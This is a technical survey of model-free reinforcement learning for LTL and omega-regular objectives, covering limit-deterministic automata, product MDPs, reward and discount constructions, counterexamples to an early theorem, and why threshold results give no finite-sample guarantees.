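# Convergence in the limit without finite-sample bounds in model-free omega-regular reinforcement learning

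## What the learner is asked to do and what kinds of guarantee exist

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. In omega-regular reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies which infinite behaviours are acceptable, usually as a formula of temporal logic. Software turns the formula into an automaton and the automaton into rewards, which a standard learning algorithm then uses. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call writing rewards by hand tedious and error-prone, whereas a formal specification has one fixed meaning.

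The approach developed between 2014 and 2022. Its theorems all guarantee that the learned behaviour becomes optimal if a discount-like parameter is close enough to one and experience is unlimited. They don't specify how close is close enough, or bound how good the behaviour is after a finite number of steps, such as a million. Any actual training run is finite and uses one particular parameter value, so whoever trains the learner has to judge how good the result is.

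### A robot, a dock and a pit

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each state has labels for the basic facts that hold there.

Most of what follows can be illustrated with a toy example in which a robot begins at a state called start. The robot should end up at a charging dock, which is labelled "safe". There is also a pit, labelled "hazard". From start, the robot can take a short path, which leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and to the pit with probability 0.2, or a slow path, which leads to the dock with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it at start. At the dock, it can stay or return to start. From the pit, it can only return to start.

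The learner sees states and labels as it visits them, but it does not know the transition probabilities. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the learner also starts without knowing which transitions are possible.

A policy is a rule for choosing each action, possibly based on the whole history so far. A positional policy depends only on the current state and never randomises. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which assigns a probability to every measurable set of infinite runs. The learner is asked to maximise the policy's satisfaction probability, which is the probability that an infinite run under the policy meets the specification.

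The specification for the robot is: reach the safe region, stay there, and never touch the hazard. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a requirement of this shape as their typical example. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about infinite runs, it reads

(F G safe) ∧ (G ¬hazard).

LTL adds two basic operators to propositional logic. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and ψ U φ means that φ holds at some point and ψ holds at every step before it. The other operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually φ", stands for "true U φ", and G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ. F G safe therefore means that the run is safe forever from some moment on. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) express balancing a pole on a cart as G up, and swinging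 a pendulum upright and holding it there as F G up.

A robot that takes the short path and then stays at the dock satisfies the specification with probability 0.8. A robot that keeps trying the slow path satisfies it with probability 1, because the chance of still being at start after n tries is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero. The slow path takes ten tries on average but is still the better choice, since satisfaction probability does not depend on how quickly the robot succeeds or how often something good happens. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 50% chance of failing altogether. The first is better by this measure, but ordinary reward maximisation could easily select the second, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from that mismatch.

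### Why the automaton has to guess, and only once

The learner needs some memory of the past to know whether it is doing well. A robot at the dock has already failed if it visited the pit earlier, even though its current location is correct. A finite automaton supplies this memory by reading the labels of the run one at a time and updating its state after each one.

An automaton on finite words accepts if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no last state, so the Büchi condition marks some transitions as accepting and accepts a run if the run takes at least one of them infinitely often. An objective is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton, possibly a nondeterministic one, accepts exactly the behaviours that meet the objective. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular objective, but some omega-regular objectives can't be expressed in LTL. For example, no LTL formula expresses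 "p holds at every second step, and the steps between are unconstrained", though a two-state Büchi automaton does.

No deterministic Büchi automaton, meaning one with a single next state for each letter, can recognise the robot's specification. Finkbeiner (2011), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, gives a short proof. Suppose such an automaton recognises "eventually always safe". It must accept an endless string of safe letters, so it takes an accepting transition after finitely many of them. If one unsafe letter is inserted at that point and followed by safe letters forever, the new word still belongs to the language. Because the automaton is deterministic, it behaves as before up to the insertion, so it must take another accepting transition somewhere after the unsafe letter. Another unsafe letter can be inserted there, and repeating this forever builds a word with infinitely many unsafe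 letters on which the automaton takes infinitely many accepting transitions. The automaton therefore accepts a word outside the language, which contradicts the assumption.

Deterministic automata with richer acceptance conditions can represent every omega-regular objective. The usual choice is the Rabin condition, which requires some transitions to occur infinitely often and others only finitely often. Early work on this problem used it, but the second requirement is awkward to express as reward.

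The alternative is a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts a word if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting run. Nondeterministic Büchi automata can express every omega-regular language. In an MDP, however, each choice must be made without seeing the future, so the learner may miss an accepting run even when one exists. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with an automaton over the letters a and b that accepts every infinite word, but only by predicting each letter before it arrives. If a fair coin generates the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1, because every sequence of tosses is in the language. But one wrong prediction rules out acceptance, and the chance of predicting n tosses correctly is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of an accepting run is 0 under any policy. They call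 an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the highest achievable probability of an accepting run equals the highest achievable satisfaction probability.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) are the usual way to get this property. An LDBA has an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and has no transitions leading out of it. In the version Bozkurt and colleagues use, the only choice is when and where to jump from the initial part to the final part. The jump consumes no letter and amounts to a single guess about the rest of the run. Not every LDBA is good for MDPs, but the standard translations from LTL produce ones that are.

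The robot's automaton needs only three states. In "waiting", it stays put while it reads no hazard and moves to "failed" if it reads one. At any time it may jump from "waiting" to "committed", which represents a guess that every letter from then on will be safe. In "committed", each safe letter triggers an accepting loop and any other letter leads to "failed", which the automaton can never leave. The coin-toss problem disappears because the guess doesn't have to be made early. The robot can wait until it is at the dock, where it can ensure that every later letter is safe.

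The guess can still go wrong during learning. A robot that commits at start has failed, and Bozkurt and colleagues note that the learner can correct such a mistake only in the next episode, after a reset. Larger formulas allow more jumps, which gives the learner more ways to guess wrong. Partly for this reason, Hahn and colleagues built automata with at most two successors per letter in their 2019 paper.

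### The product MDP and its end components

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs, and the automaton's jump becomes one more action for the learner, here "commit", which changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is. On every other action the automaton reads the label of the state that the robot is leaving. Starting from (start, waiting) and following every action gives this:

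| Product state | Action | Next product state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start, waiting) | short | (dock, waiting) 0.8; (pit, waiting) 0.2 | no |
| (start, waiting) | slow | (dock, waiting) 0.1; (start, waiting) 0.9 | no |
| (start, waiting) | commit | (start, committed) | no |
| (dock, waiting) | stay | (dock, waiting) | no |
| (dock, waiting) | leave | (start, waiting) | no |
| (dock, waiting) | commit | (dock, committed) | no |
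| (pit, waiting) | climb | (start, failed) | no |
| (pit, waiting) | commit | (pit, committed) | no |
| (dock, committed) | stay | (dock, committed) | yes |
| (dock, committed) | leave | (start, committed) | yes |
| (start, committed) | short or slow | some location, failed | no |
| (pit, committed) | climb | (start, failed) | no |
| any location, failed | any | some location, failed | no |

All nine possible pairs occur. Committing in the pit is pointless because the next letter the automaton reads is the hazard. The products in published experiments are larger but of the same kind. Bozkurt and colleagues report one specification with a 4-state LDBA and an 80-state product, and another with a 47-state automaton and a 940-state product.

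A run's long-term behavior depends on end components. An end component is a set of states, with a selection of actions for each, that is closed (the selected actions never lead outside) and strongly connected (every state can reach every other using those actions). Once a run enters an end component, some policy keeps it there forever and takes every selected action infinitely often, with probability 1. If the component contains an accepting transition, that policy satisfies the Büchi condition.

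The robot's product has one accepting end component, which consists of (dock, committed) with the action "stay". The failed states together form a large rejecting component in which the robot can move between start, dock and pit forever. A less obvious rejecting component consists of (start, waiting) and (dock, waiting), with the actions "slow", "stay" and "leave". It excludes the short path because that path can lead into the pit.

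A robot that sits at the dock forever and never commits to leaving the waiting component meets the original specification, but its run in the product never takes an accepting transition. Acceptance in the product can therefore understate how good a policy is. It never overstates it, and for a suitable LDBA some positional policy on the product attains the true optimum, so maximising acceptance is still the right objective.

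The table also contains a transient accepting transition. The robot takes it by leaving the dock after committing, and can do so only once before it fails. Such a transition can earn reward without contributing to satisfaction.

The maximum satisfaction probability equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. When the transition probabilities are known, graph algorithms can find these components and linear programming can find a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching them, in time polynomial in the size of the product. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. A model-based learner would first estimate and store them. The model-free methods discussed here instead learn values directly from observed transitions and never build the graph, which saves memory and makes them compatible with off-the-shelf algorithms.

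### Q-learning and the discount factor

The usual algorithm is Q-learning. It keeps one number Q(s, a) for every product state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

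where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is a fresh estimate built from a single observation, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards it. No transition probability appears anywhere. When training stops, the learner's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

A discounted learner multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number below one. These weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that would have the same total weight without discounting. The horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 100,000 at 0.99999. Rewards beyond it still count, and for γ near one they carry a little over a third of the total weight.

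Bozkurt and colleagues explain why γ cannot be set to exactly one, even though satisfaction probability involves no discounting. In the failed states, every reward is zero. With γ = 1, the update leaves the values of these states unchanged whether they are all 0 or all 1. If the table starts at 1, it stays there, and the learner keeps giving failed states the value of certain success. With γ below one, zero is the only value for these states that the update leaves unchanged.

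So the learner has to discount, and discounting can change which policy is optimal. Suppose each accepting transition gives reward 1 and every other transition gives 0. (This simple reward works for the robot but fails in some other environments, and the constructions that work in general are more careful.) From start, the short path has 0.8 times the value of immediate arrival at the dock, and persisting on the slow path has 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ) times that value. At γ = 0.95 the slow path's factor is about 0.69, so the discounted optimum is the short path, with its 20% chance of the pit. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 0.92, and the slow path is optimal. The optimum switches at γ ≈ 0.972, an effective horizon of 36 steps. If the slow path succeeded only one time in a hundred, it would switch at about 0.9975, or nearly 400 steps.

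### Three kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers three different statements in this literature.

The most common guarantee is that, above some threshold value of the parameter, every policy that is optimal for the surrogate objective (the discounted or otherwise modified reward) also maximises the satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues proved this for their construction in 2018, and Bozkurt and colleagues proved it for theirs in 2019. Both arguments rely on a finite product having only finitely many positional policies, so there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. As the parameter approaches one, the surrogate value of each policy approaches its satisfaction probability, and once the remaining error is small compared with the gap, no inferior policy can be optimal for the surrogate. This proves that a threshold exists but gives little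 help in choosing a parameter value, because both the gap and the error depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not have. The robot's threshold moved from 0.972 to 0.9975 when one of those probabilities changed. In 2025, Kazemi and colleagues still listed the difficulty of estimating the threshold among the main obstacles to using discounted methods for long-run objectives.

Convergence in the limit is a property of the algorithm. If γ is fixed below one, the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, then the Q-table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the surrogate. This does not guarantee that those values belong to a policy that satisfies the specification. At γ = 0.95 the robot's learner converges but takes the short path, and its training curves would look as good as those of a learner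 with γ above the threshold. The theorem also gives no guarantee about any finite stage of training. For example, scrambling the table after the first billion updates would not change the limit.

A user would want a finite-sample guarantee. For a given tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it provides a number of samples N, computable in advance, after which the learned policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. To be useful, N must depend only on quantities the user knows.

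Neither a threshold nor convergence in the limit provides such an N, even when a learner has both. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two environments. In each, an agent starts in a state with two actions and must eventually reach a goal. In one environment, the left action leads to the goal with probability p and the right action leads to a dead end with probability p; in the other, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in the starting state. Until it has seen at least one departure from that state, the agent cannot tell the two environments apart and can only guess which action is right. The chance of seeing a departure within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in ten thousand, the agent has about a 90% chance of learning nothing from a thousand samples. A larger N helps for that p, but no fixed N is enough for every p.

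Both environments are finite MDPs with an LTL objective, so the threshold theorems and the convergence of Q-learning apply to them. An agent with unlimited experience learns the right action in either one, but no single N works for every p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth cannot be settled within a fixed number of steps, including the robot's specification.

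They also conjecture that the surrogate objectives, at a fixed parameter value, have finite-sample guarantees, as ordinary discounted reward does. Such a bound would apply only to the surrogate value. At γ = 0.95, it could guarantee that the robot's policy is nearly optimal for the discounted reward after a known number of samples, even though that policy would still send the robot into the pit one time in five.

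## Turning the specification into rewards

Outside the robot example, giving one point per accepting transition can select a policy that often fails, even though another policy would always succeed. The first published proposal had this flaw, and understanding it makes the later constructions easier to follow.

### Rewarding Rabin pairs

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues made the proposal in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They translate the specification into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of automaton states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often.

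Each pair i has its own reward function, which gives a positive reward w_G in states of Gᵢ, a negative reward w_B in states of Bᵢ, and zero elsewhere. The learner trains once per pair, and the user then checks whether one of the resulting policies satisfies the specification with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues' learner keeps a table of transition frequencies, so it isn't strictly model-free, but the rewards don't depend on that table.

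Their theorem covers the case where some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. In that case, there exist a pair i\*, a discount factor γ\* below one and a penalty w_B\* such that any algorithm that optimises the reward for pair i\*, with γ ≥ γ\* and w_B ≤ w_B\*, finds such a policy. For specifications that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, they only conjectured that suitable weights would maximise the satisfaction probability.

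Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the theorem is false, using two environments of four cells each.

The first is a two-by-two grid. In each cell the agent can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. It starts in one corner. The cell beside it in the row has the label g₀, the other neighbour has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The specification is

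(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

so the agent must settle in g₀ forever or in g₁ forever, and must never touch b. This is easy: go once, then rest. Either neighbour will do, and the satisfaction probability is 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. Under the rewards for the g₀ pair, settling in g₁ counts as a failure. An agent trained on them therefore moves again if it lands in g₁, because it may return to the start and reach g₀ next time, although it may instead end up in b. Let x be its probability of ending in g₀. It reaches g₀ directly with probability p. Otherwise it lands in g₁, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p. So x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the g₁ pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both are 2/3, so each trained policy fails a third of the time, and raising γ or the penalty doesn't help.

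The mistake appears in the 2014 proof, where Sadigh and colleagues assert, without proving it, that a policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 exactly when the same pair is satisfied in every recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that a Markov chain never leaves after entering, and in which it visits every state infinitely often. But the acceptance condition lets different runs satisfy different pairs, as they must in the grid.

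Using only automata with a single pair does not avoid the problem, as the second counterexample shows. Its one pair has an empty B, so the condition is a Büchi condition and the penalty never applies. The specification, G ¬b ∧ G F g, requires the agent never to touch b and to visit g infinitely often. The agent has two strategies. The first is certain to succeed and takes an accepting transition at every second step. With probability p, the second takes an accepting transition at every step; otherwise it violates the specification at the outset and earns nothing.

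With one point per accepting transition, the safe strategy earns an average of half a point per step and the risky one earns p. If p = 0.9, the discounted totals are about 50 for the safe strategy and 90 for the risky one at γ = 0.99, and about 500 and 900 at γ = 0.999. Moving γ closer to one does not help, because the comparison approaches one of average reward per step, which is higher for the wrong strategy whenever p is above one half.

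The proof fails here for another reason. It compares what the two policies would earn from a state where the bad policy is already stuck, and assumes that the good policy would still succeed from there. But no policy can succeed once the agent has reached b, and the good policy is better because it never reaches b.

This second counterexample matters more for later work because it refutes the one-point rule for any Büchi automaton, so switching to limit-deterministic automata doesn't remove it. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which presents a software tool for learning omega-regular objectives, accordingly warns that one of the tool's reward schemes may produce sub-optimal strategies, while the others are correct.

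The flaw can be hard to notice in practice. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues trained a Q-learner with the one-point rule on this environment, and the learner returned the safe strategy. The risky strategy maximises this reward, so they concluded that Q-learning had not converged.

### Ending the run with a small probability

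A run satisfies a Büchi condition exactly when it contains infinitely many accepting transitions. The reward should therefore give little credit for a few accepting transitions and barely distinguish between many and very many. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed a construction that does this with a lottery.

The product MDP is given one new state, the sink, which the run never leaves once it enters. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, for a fixed ζ between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before. The learner gets reward 1 for entering the sink and no other reward, so its surrogate objective is the probability of reaching the sink.

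A run that takes n accepting transitions in the original product reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If it takes infinitely many, it reaches the sink with probability 1, however rarely they occur. In the second counterexample, the safe strategy now scores 1 and the risky one 0.9.

Transient accepting transitions still give some credit to runs that fail the specification. For example, a robot that leaves the dock after committing is certain to fail, but it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ.

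The size of this error can be bounded exactly. Fix a positional policy and a starting state, and write

- a for the probability that the run in the original product is accepting,
- p(ζ) for the probability of reaching the sink,
- f for the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a recurrent class.

Then, for every ζ between 0 and 1,

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f.

This proof is a slightly shorter arrangement of the original argument. Let N be the number of accepting transitions on a run of the original product, which may be infinite. By the lottery argument, p(ζ) is the expected value of 1 − ζᴺ, with ζ^∞ taken to be 0.

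With probability 1 the run ends up in some recurrent class. If the class contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often and is accepting. These runs have total probability a, and each contributes exactly 1 to the expectation. The remaining runs each contribute between 0 and 1, so a ≤ p(ζ).

For the upper bound, consider a run that isn't accepting. Its recurrent class contains no accepting transition, so all N of them came earlier, and N is finite. For any finite n,

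1 − ζⁿ = (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹) ≤ n(1 − ζ),

because each of the n terms in the second bracket is at most 1. Averaged over the runs that fail, this adds at most (1 − ζ) f. Finally, f is finite, because a finite Markov chain takes a finite expected number of steps to enter a recurrent class. ∎

The error can change which policy a learner chooses. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.8, and its failing runs take no accepting transitions. Policy B succeeds with probability 0.7, and each of its failing runs takes ten accepting transitions before it gets stuck. Both enter an accepting recurrent class directly when they succeed, so f is 0 for A and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for B. The score of A is 0.8 at every ζ. The score of B is 0.7 + 0.3(1 − ζ¹⁰), which is 0.895 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.729 at ζ = 0.99. A learner would therefore choose B, the worse policy, at ζ = 0.9 and A at ζ = 0.99. The upper bound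 for B at ζ = 0.99 is 0.73, which is nearly tight.

The inequality limits the damage at any ζ. Suppose a policy maximises the probability of reaching the sink. Its score is at least that of the truly best policy, which in turn is at least the best satisfaction probability a\*. Its score is also at most its own a + (1 − ζ) f. Putting these together,

a\* − a ≤ (1 − ζ) f,

so the policy loses at most (1 − ζ) f in satisfaction probability. If (1 − ζ) f is smaller than the gap between the best positional policy and the next best, for every positional policy, then no inferior policy can win. This proves the main theorem of Hahn and colleagues: "There exists a threshold ζ′ ∈ ]0,1[ such that, for all ζ > ζ′", every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability.

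If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, there is no threshold and every ζ works. The best score is then 1, and a policy can score 1 only if none of its runs ends in a rejecting recurrent class. This applies to the robot, because the slow path is certain to succeed.

That holds for exact scores, but a learner has only estimates. Hahn and colleagues tested an environment with two chains of states. One has many accepting transitions but ends in a rejecting component, while the other has none until it reaches an accepting component. In theory the second chain is better at every ζ. But if the first chain had 20 accepting transitions, its score at ζ = 0.5 would be within a millionth of 1. After 20,000 episodes at low ζ, Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains and mixed them, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. The probability jumped to 1 once ζ was high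 enough for the estimates to differ.

### Two discount factors

The sink construction has two practical drawbacks. A successful run takes an average of 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions to receive a reward, which is 100 at ζ = 0.99, so most training steps bring no reward. The objective is also undiscounted, while Q-learning needs a discount factor below one to have a unique solution. Bozkurt and colleagues addressed both in 2019 by rewarding the learner immediately and making the discount factor depend on the state.

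Their construction uses two numbers below one, γ_B and γ:

- in an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and the learner multiplies everything later by γ_B;
- in any other state, the reward is 0, and the learner multiplies everything later by γ.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all the states before it. When γ = 1, the first visit to an accepting state contributes 1 − γ_B, the second (1 − γ_B)γ_B, the third (1 − γ_B)γ_B², and n visits contribute 1 − γ_Bⁿ in total. This is the probability of reaching the sink in the lottery when ζ = γ_B. The new return is therefore the old score split across the visits to accepting states, with an extra discount γ for every step spent outside them.

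The extra discount can do harm. Suppose a policy has reached an accepting recurrent class and goes round a fixed cycle, with m non-accepting steps between one accepting state and the next. Its satisfaction probability from there is 1, so its value v at the accepting state ought to be close to 1. One trip round the cycle gives

v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γᵐ v, and hence v = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γᵐ).

Since 1 − γᵐ ≤ m(1 − γ), it follows that

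v ≥ 1 / (1 + m · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

As γ and γ_B approach 1, this lower bound becomes exact. If the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to a constant c, then v tends to 1/(1 + cm). When c is positive, a policy that is certain to succeed gets a value below 1, and the value falls as the time between accepting states grows. With γ = γ_B, c is 1 and v tends to 1/(1 + m), the fraction of time the run spends in accepting states. This is the average reward again, so the second Rabin counterexample still applies. The safe strategy has m = 1 and a value of 1/2, which is lower than the risky strategy's 0.9.

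Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Both discount factors approach one, but γ must approach it faster, so that the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero. Setting γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) works, because the ratio is then √(1 − γ). In the second Rabin counterexample, the safe strategy wins near the limit once the ratio is below 1/9. Longer cycles need a smaller ratio. At γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values used in their experiments, the ratio is 0.001. A cycle with 100 non-accepting steps then has a value of about 0.91, and one with 1,000 has a value of about 0.50, although both satisfy the Büchi condition with certainty.

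By their limit theorem, if the ratio meets this condition, the value of every state under every positional policy tends to P, the satisfaction probability from that state, as γ → 1. The proof bounds the value from above and below.

1. Inside an accepting recurrent class, the time between visits to a given accepting state is random, but its mean is finite. Because γˣ is a convex function of x, the expected discount over a random time is at least the discount over the mean time (Jensen's inequality). So the calculation for the fixed cycle still gives a lower bound, with the mean in place of m, and the values of these accepting states tend to 1.

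2. An accepting run needs some time to reach such a state. Let k be the mean of this time over accepting runs. A step towards it reduces the return by a factor of γ at worst, so the accepting runs contribute at least γᵏ · v_min · P to the value, where v_min is the smallest of the values from step 1. As γ → 1 this tends to P. Rewards are never negative, so the value is at least this large.

3. A run that isn't accepting enters a rejecting recurrent class after a mean time of k′ steps, and it can't visit an accepting state more than once per step before that. By the same convexity argument, its expected return is at most 1 − γ_B^k′. Accepting runs return at most 1. The value is therefore at most P + (1 − γ_B^k′)(1 − P), which also tends to P.

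Step 3, like the upper bound for the sink, accounts for the credit that failing runs get for transient visits. Steps 1 and 2 deal with an error that the sink construction avoids, because it scores slow and fast successes equally. The delay in step 2 affects the robot. Once it has committed at the dock and stays there, every state it visits is accepting, so its value is exactly 1 for any γ_B. On the way to the dock, though, each step multiplies the value by γ, so the slow path has a higher value than the short one only when γ is above 0.972, as under the one-point rule, whereas without γ any ζ would have been good enough.

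Bozkurt and colleagues use the limit theorem to derive a guarantee for optimal policies. "There exists a γ′ such that for all γ > γ′", the policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability. The argument from the gap between policies also applies here, but every value must be within half the gap of the satisfaction probability it approximates. For the sink, an error smaller than the full gap was enough because the error could only be upwards.

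### What the later variants change

The first construction used a random sink and the second used a pair of linked discount factors, so they looked quite different when they appeared. In a short note from January, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed how to get from the first to something very close to the second. They expanded the note into the *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes* paper.

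They first keep the sink but give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads there. A run can enter the sink only once, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ. The probability p(ζ) of reaching the sink is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, so the expected total reward is p(ζ)/(1 − ζ). This multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

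Next they remove the sink. With the sink, a run would have survived i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ, so without it the next accepting transition earns ζⁱ instead of 1. This is a biased discount, applied only when the learner has just earned a reward. The expected reward is still p(ζ)/(1 − ζ), so the bracket inequality and the threshold carry over without a new proof. The theorem begins "There is a ζ₀ ∈ ]0,1[ such that, for all ζ ∈ [ζ₀, 1[".

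A Q-learner also applies a discount γ at every step. The total discount is then ζγ at accepting transitions and γ elsewhere, which is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζγ. ζ has to be high enough for the surrogate to rank policies correctly, while γ makes Q-learning converge. If the user fixes ζ first and then moves γ towards one, 1 − γ_B never falls below 1 − ζ, so the condition that the ratio goes to zero is met automatically. The order of limits also matters for the learning rate. Hahn and colleagues point out that Q-learning gives the right values if the learning rate goes to zero before γ goes to one, but not if the order is reversed.

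Rewards that are equivalent in theory can behave differently in training. In their experiments, the sink reward and the biased discount performed similarly. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, with the sink still in place, led Q-learning to overestimate the value of the starting state by a factor of up to about 3.5. They attribute this to the reward's high variance combined with Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate.

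Voloshin and colleagues (2023) also discount the return only at accepting visits, and they call this eventual discounting. Multiplying their return by one minus the discount factor gives p(ζ) with ζ equal to the discount factor, so the bracket inequality applies directly.

Oura and colleagues (2020) define rewards for generalised Büchi automata, which accept a run only if it visits each of several accepting sets infinitely often. If every visit to any set were rewarded, a run could collect reward from one set forever without visiting the others. They therefore record which sets the run has visited in the current round, and reward only visits to a set that is still missing. This brings rewards earlier than waiting for a complete round would, but it doesn't settle how to discount. With a single accepting set and an ordinary discount factor, the rule again gives one point per accepting transition,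 and the second Rabin counterexample applies.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes the reward depend on how many accepting states the run has visited. A counter in the product MDP goes up by one at each accepting visit, up to a fixed maximum K. An accepting visit at counter value n earns Rₙ and discounts later rewards by 1 − Rₙ. All other steps earn nothing and have discount γ. The motivating example is an environment where some accepting states are easy to find but lead into a dead end, while the good path takes more exploration. Making the rewards small for the first few visits and larger for later ones gives the learner less reason to settle for the dead end. With K = 0 there is only one reward level, U, and the scheme is that of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

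The lottery picture still applies, but each ticket wins with probability Rₙ instead of a constant 1 − ζ. If γ were 1, a run with finitely many accepting visits would earn at most the sum of its Rₙ, and the upper end of the bracket would become a + U f, where U is the largest reward allowed. By Shao's theorem, "there exists an upper bound U ∈ (0,1] for rewards" and a discount factor γ for which the optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability.

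Unlike the other works, the thesis proposes values for both. It describes U = 1/C as sufficient, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting recurrent class. The example with policies A and B suggests that this value isn't small enough in general. The failing runs of B make ten accepting visits, so U would be 0.1. With K = 0, that corresponds to ζ = 0.9, and the learner then prefers the worse policy.

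| Construction | At an accepting state or transition | Elsewhere | Quantifier in the optimality theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2014 (refuted) | reward w_G, discount γ | penalty w_B in states of B; discount γ | "there exists" a pair, a γ\* and a w_B\* |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018 | move to a sink worth 1 with probability 1 − ζ | no reward, no discount | "There exists a threshold ζ′", for all ζ > ζ′ |
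| Bozkurt and colleagues, 2019 | reward 1 − γ_B, discount γ_B | no reward, discount γ | "There exists a γ′", for all γ > γ′ |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2020 | reward 1, discount ζ | no reward, no discount | "There is a ζ₀", for all ζ from ζ₀ up to 1 |
| Shao, 2025 | reward Rₙ ≤ U, discount 1 − Rₙ | no reward, discount γ | "there exists an upper bound U" and a γ |

All five theorems, including the false one, have the same logical form. The theorems of 2018, 2019 and 2020 also state that every larger parameter value works, so a user who suspects that ζ is too low can raise it without risking correctness. Shao's theorem, as worded, states only that some pair of U and γ works.

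Kazemi and colleagues maximise average reward, so they need no discount factor. This works because they consider only absolute liveness specifications. If a run satisfies such a specification, it still does after any finite prefix is added to its start.

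## Choosing the discount factor

The user has to set ζ, or γ_B and γ, before training starts. The threshold theorems guarantee only that some value close enough to one will work. Each proof builds its threshold from a few quantities, and these show why the user can't calculate the threshold in advance.

### What the threshold depends on

The sink construction has the simpler condition. By the bracket inequality, no inferior policy can rank above the best one if (1 − ζ) f is always smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best positional policy and the next best. As before, f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a recurrent class.

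Hahn and colleagues therefore take f_max, the largest f of any positional policy from any state, and choose the threshold so that (1 − ζ) f_max is smaller than the gap. Solved for ζ, the condition is

ζ > 1 − gap / f_max.

With a gap of 0.1 and an f_max of 100, any ζ above 0.999 is enough.

Bozkurt and colleagues use d_min, the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies from the same state. They require every policy's surrogate value to be within d_min/2 of its satisfaction probability.

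Their proof stops at the existence of such a γ, but their own bounds on the value yield an explicit condition. Let k be the longest mean time that accepting runs take to reach a recurrent accepting state, k′ the longest mean time that failing runs take to get stuck, and m the longest mean time between visits to a recurrent accepting state, all over every policy and starting state. Since 1 − γᵏ is at most k(1 − γ), it is enough that

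k′ (1 − γ_B) < d_min/2 and (k + m/(1 − γ_B)) (1 − γ) < d_min/2.

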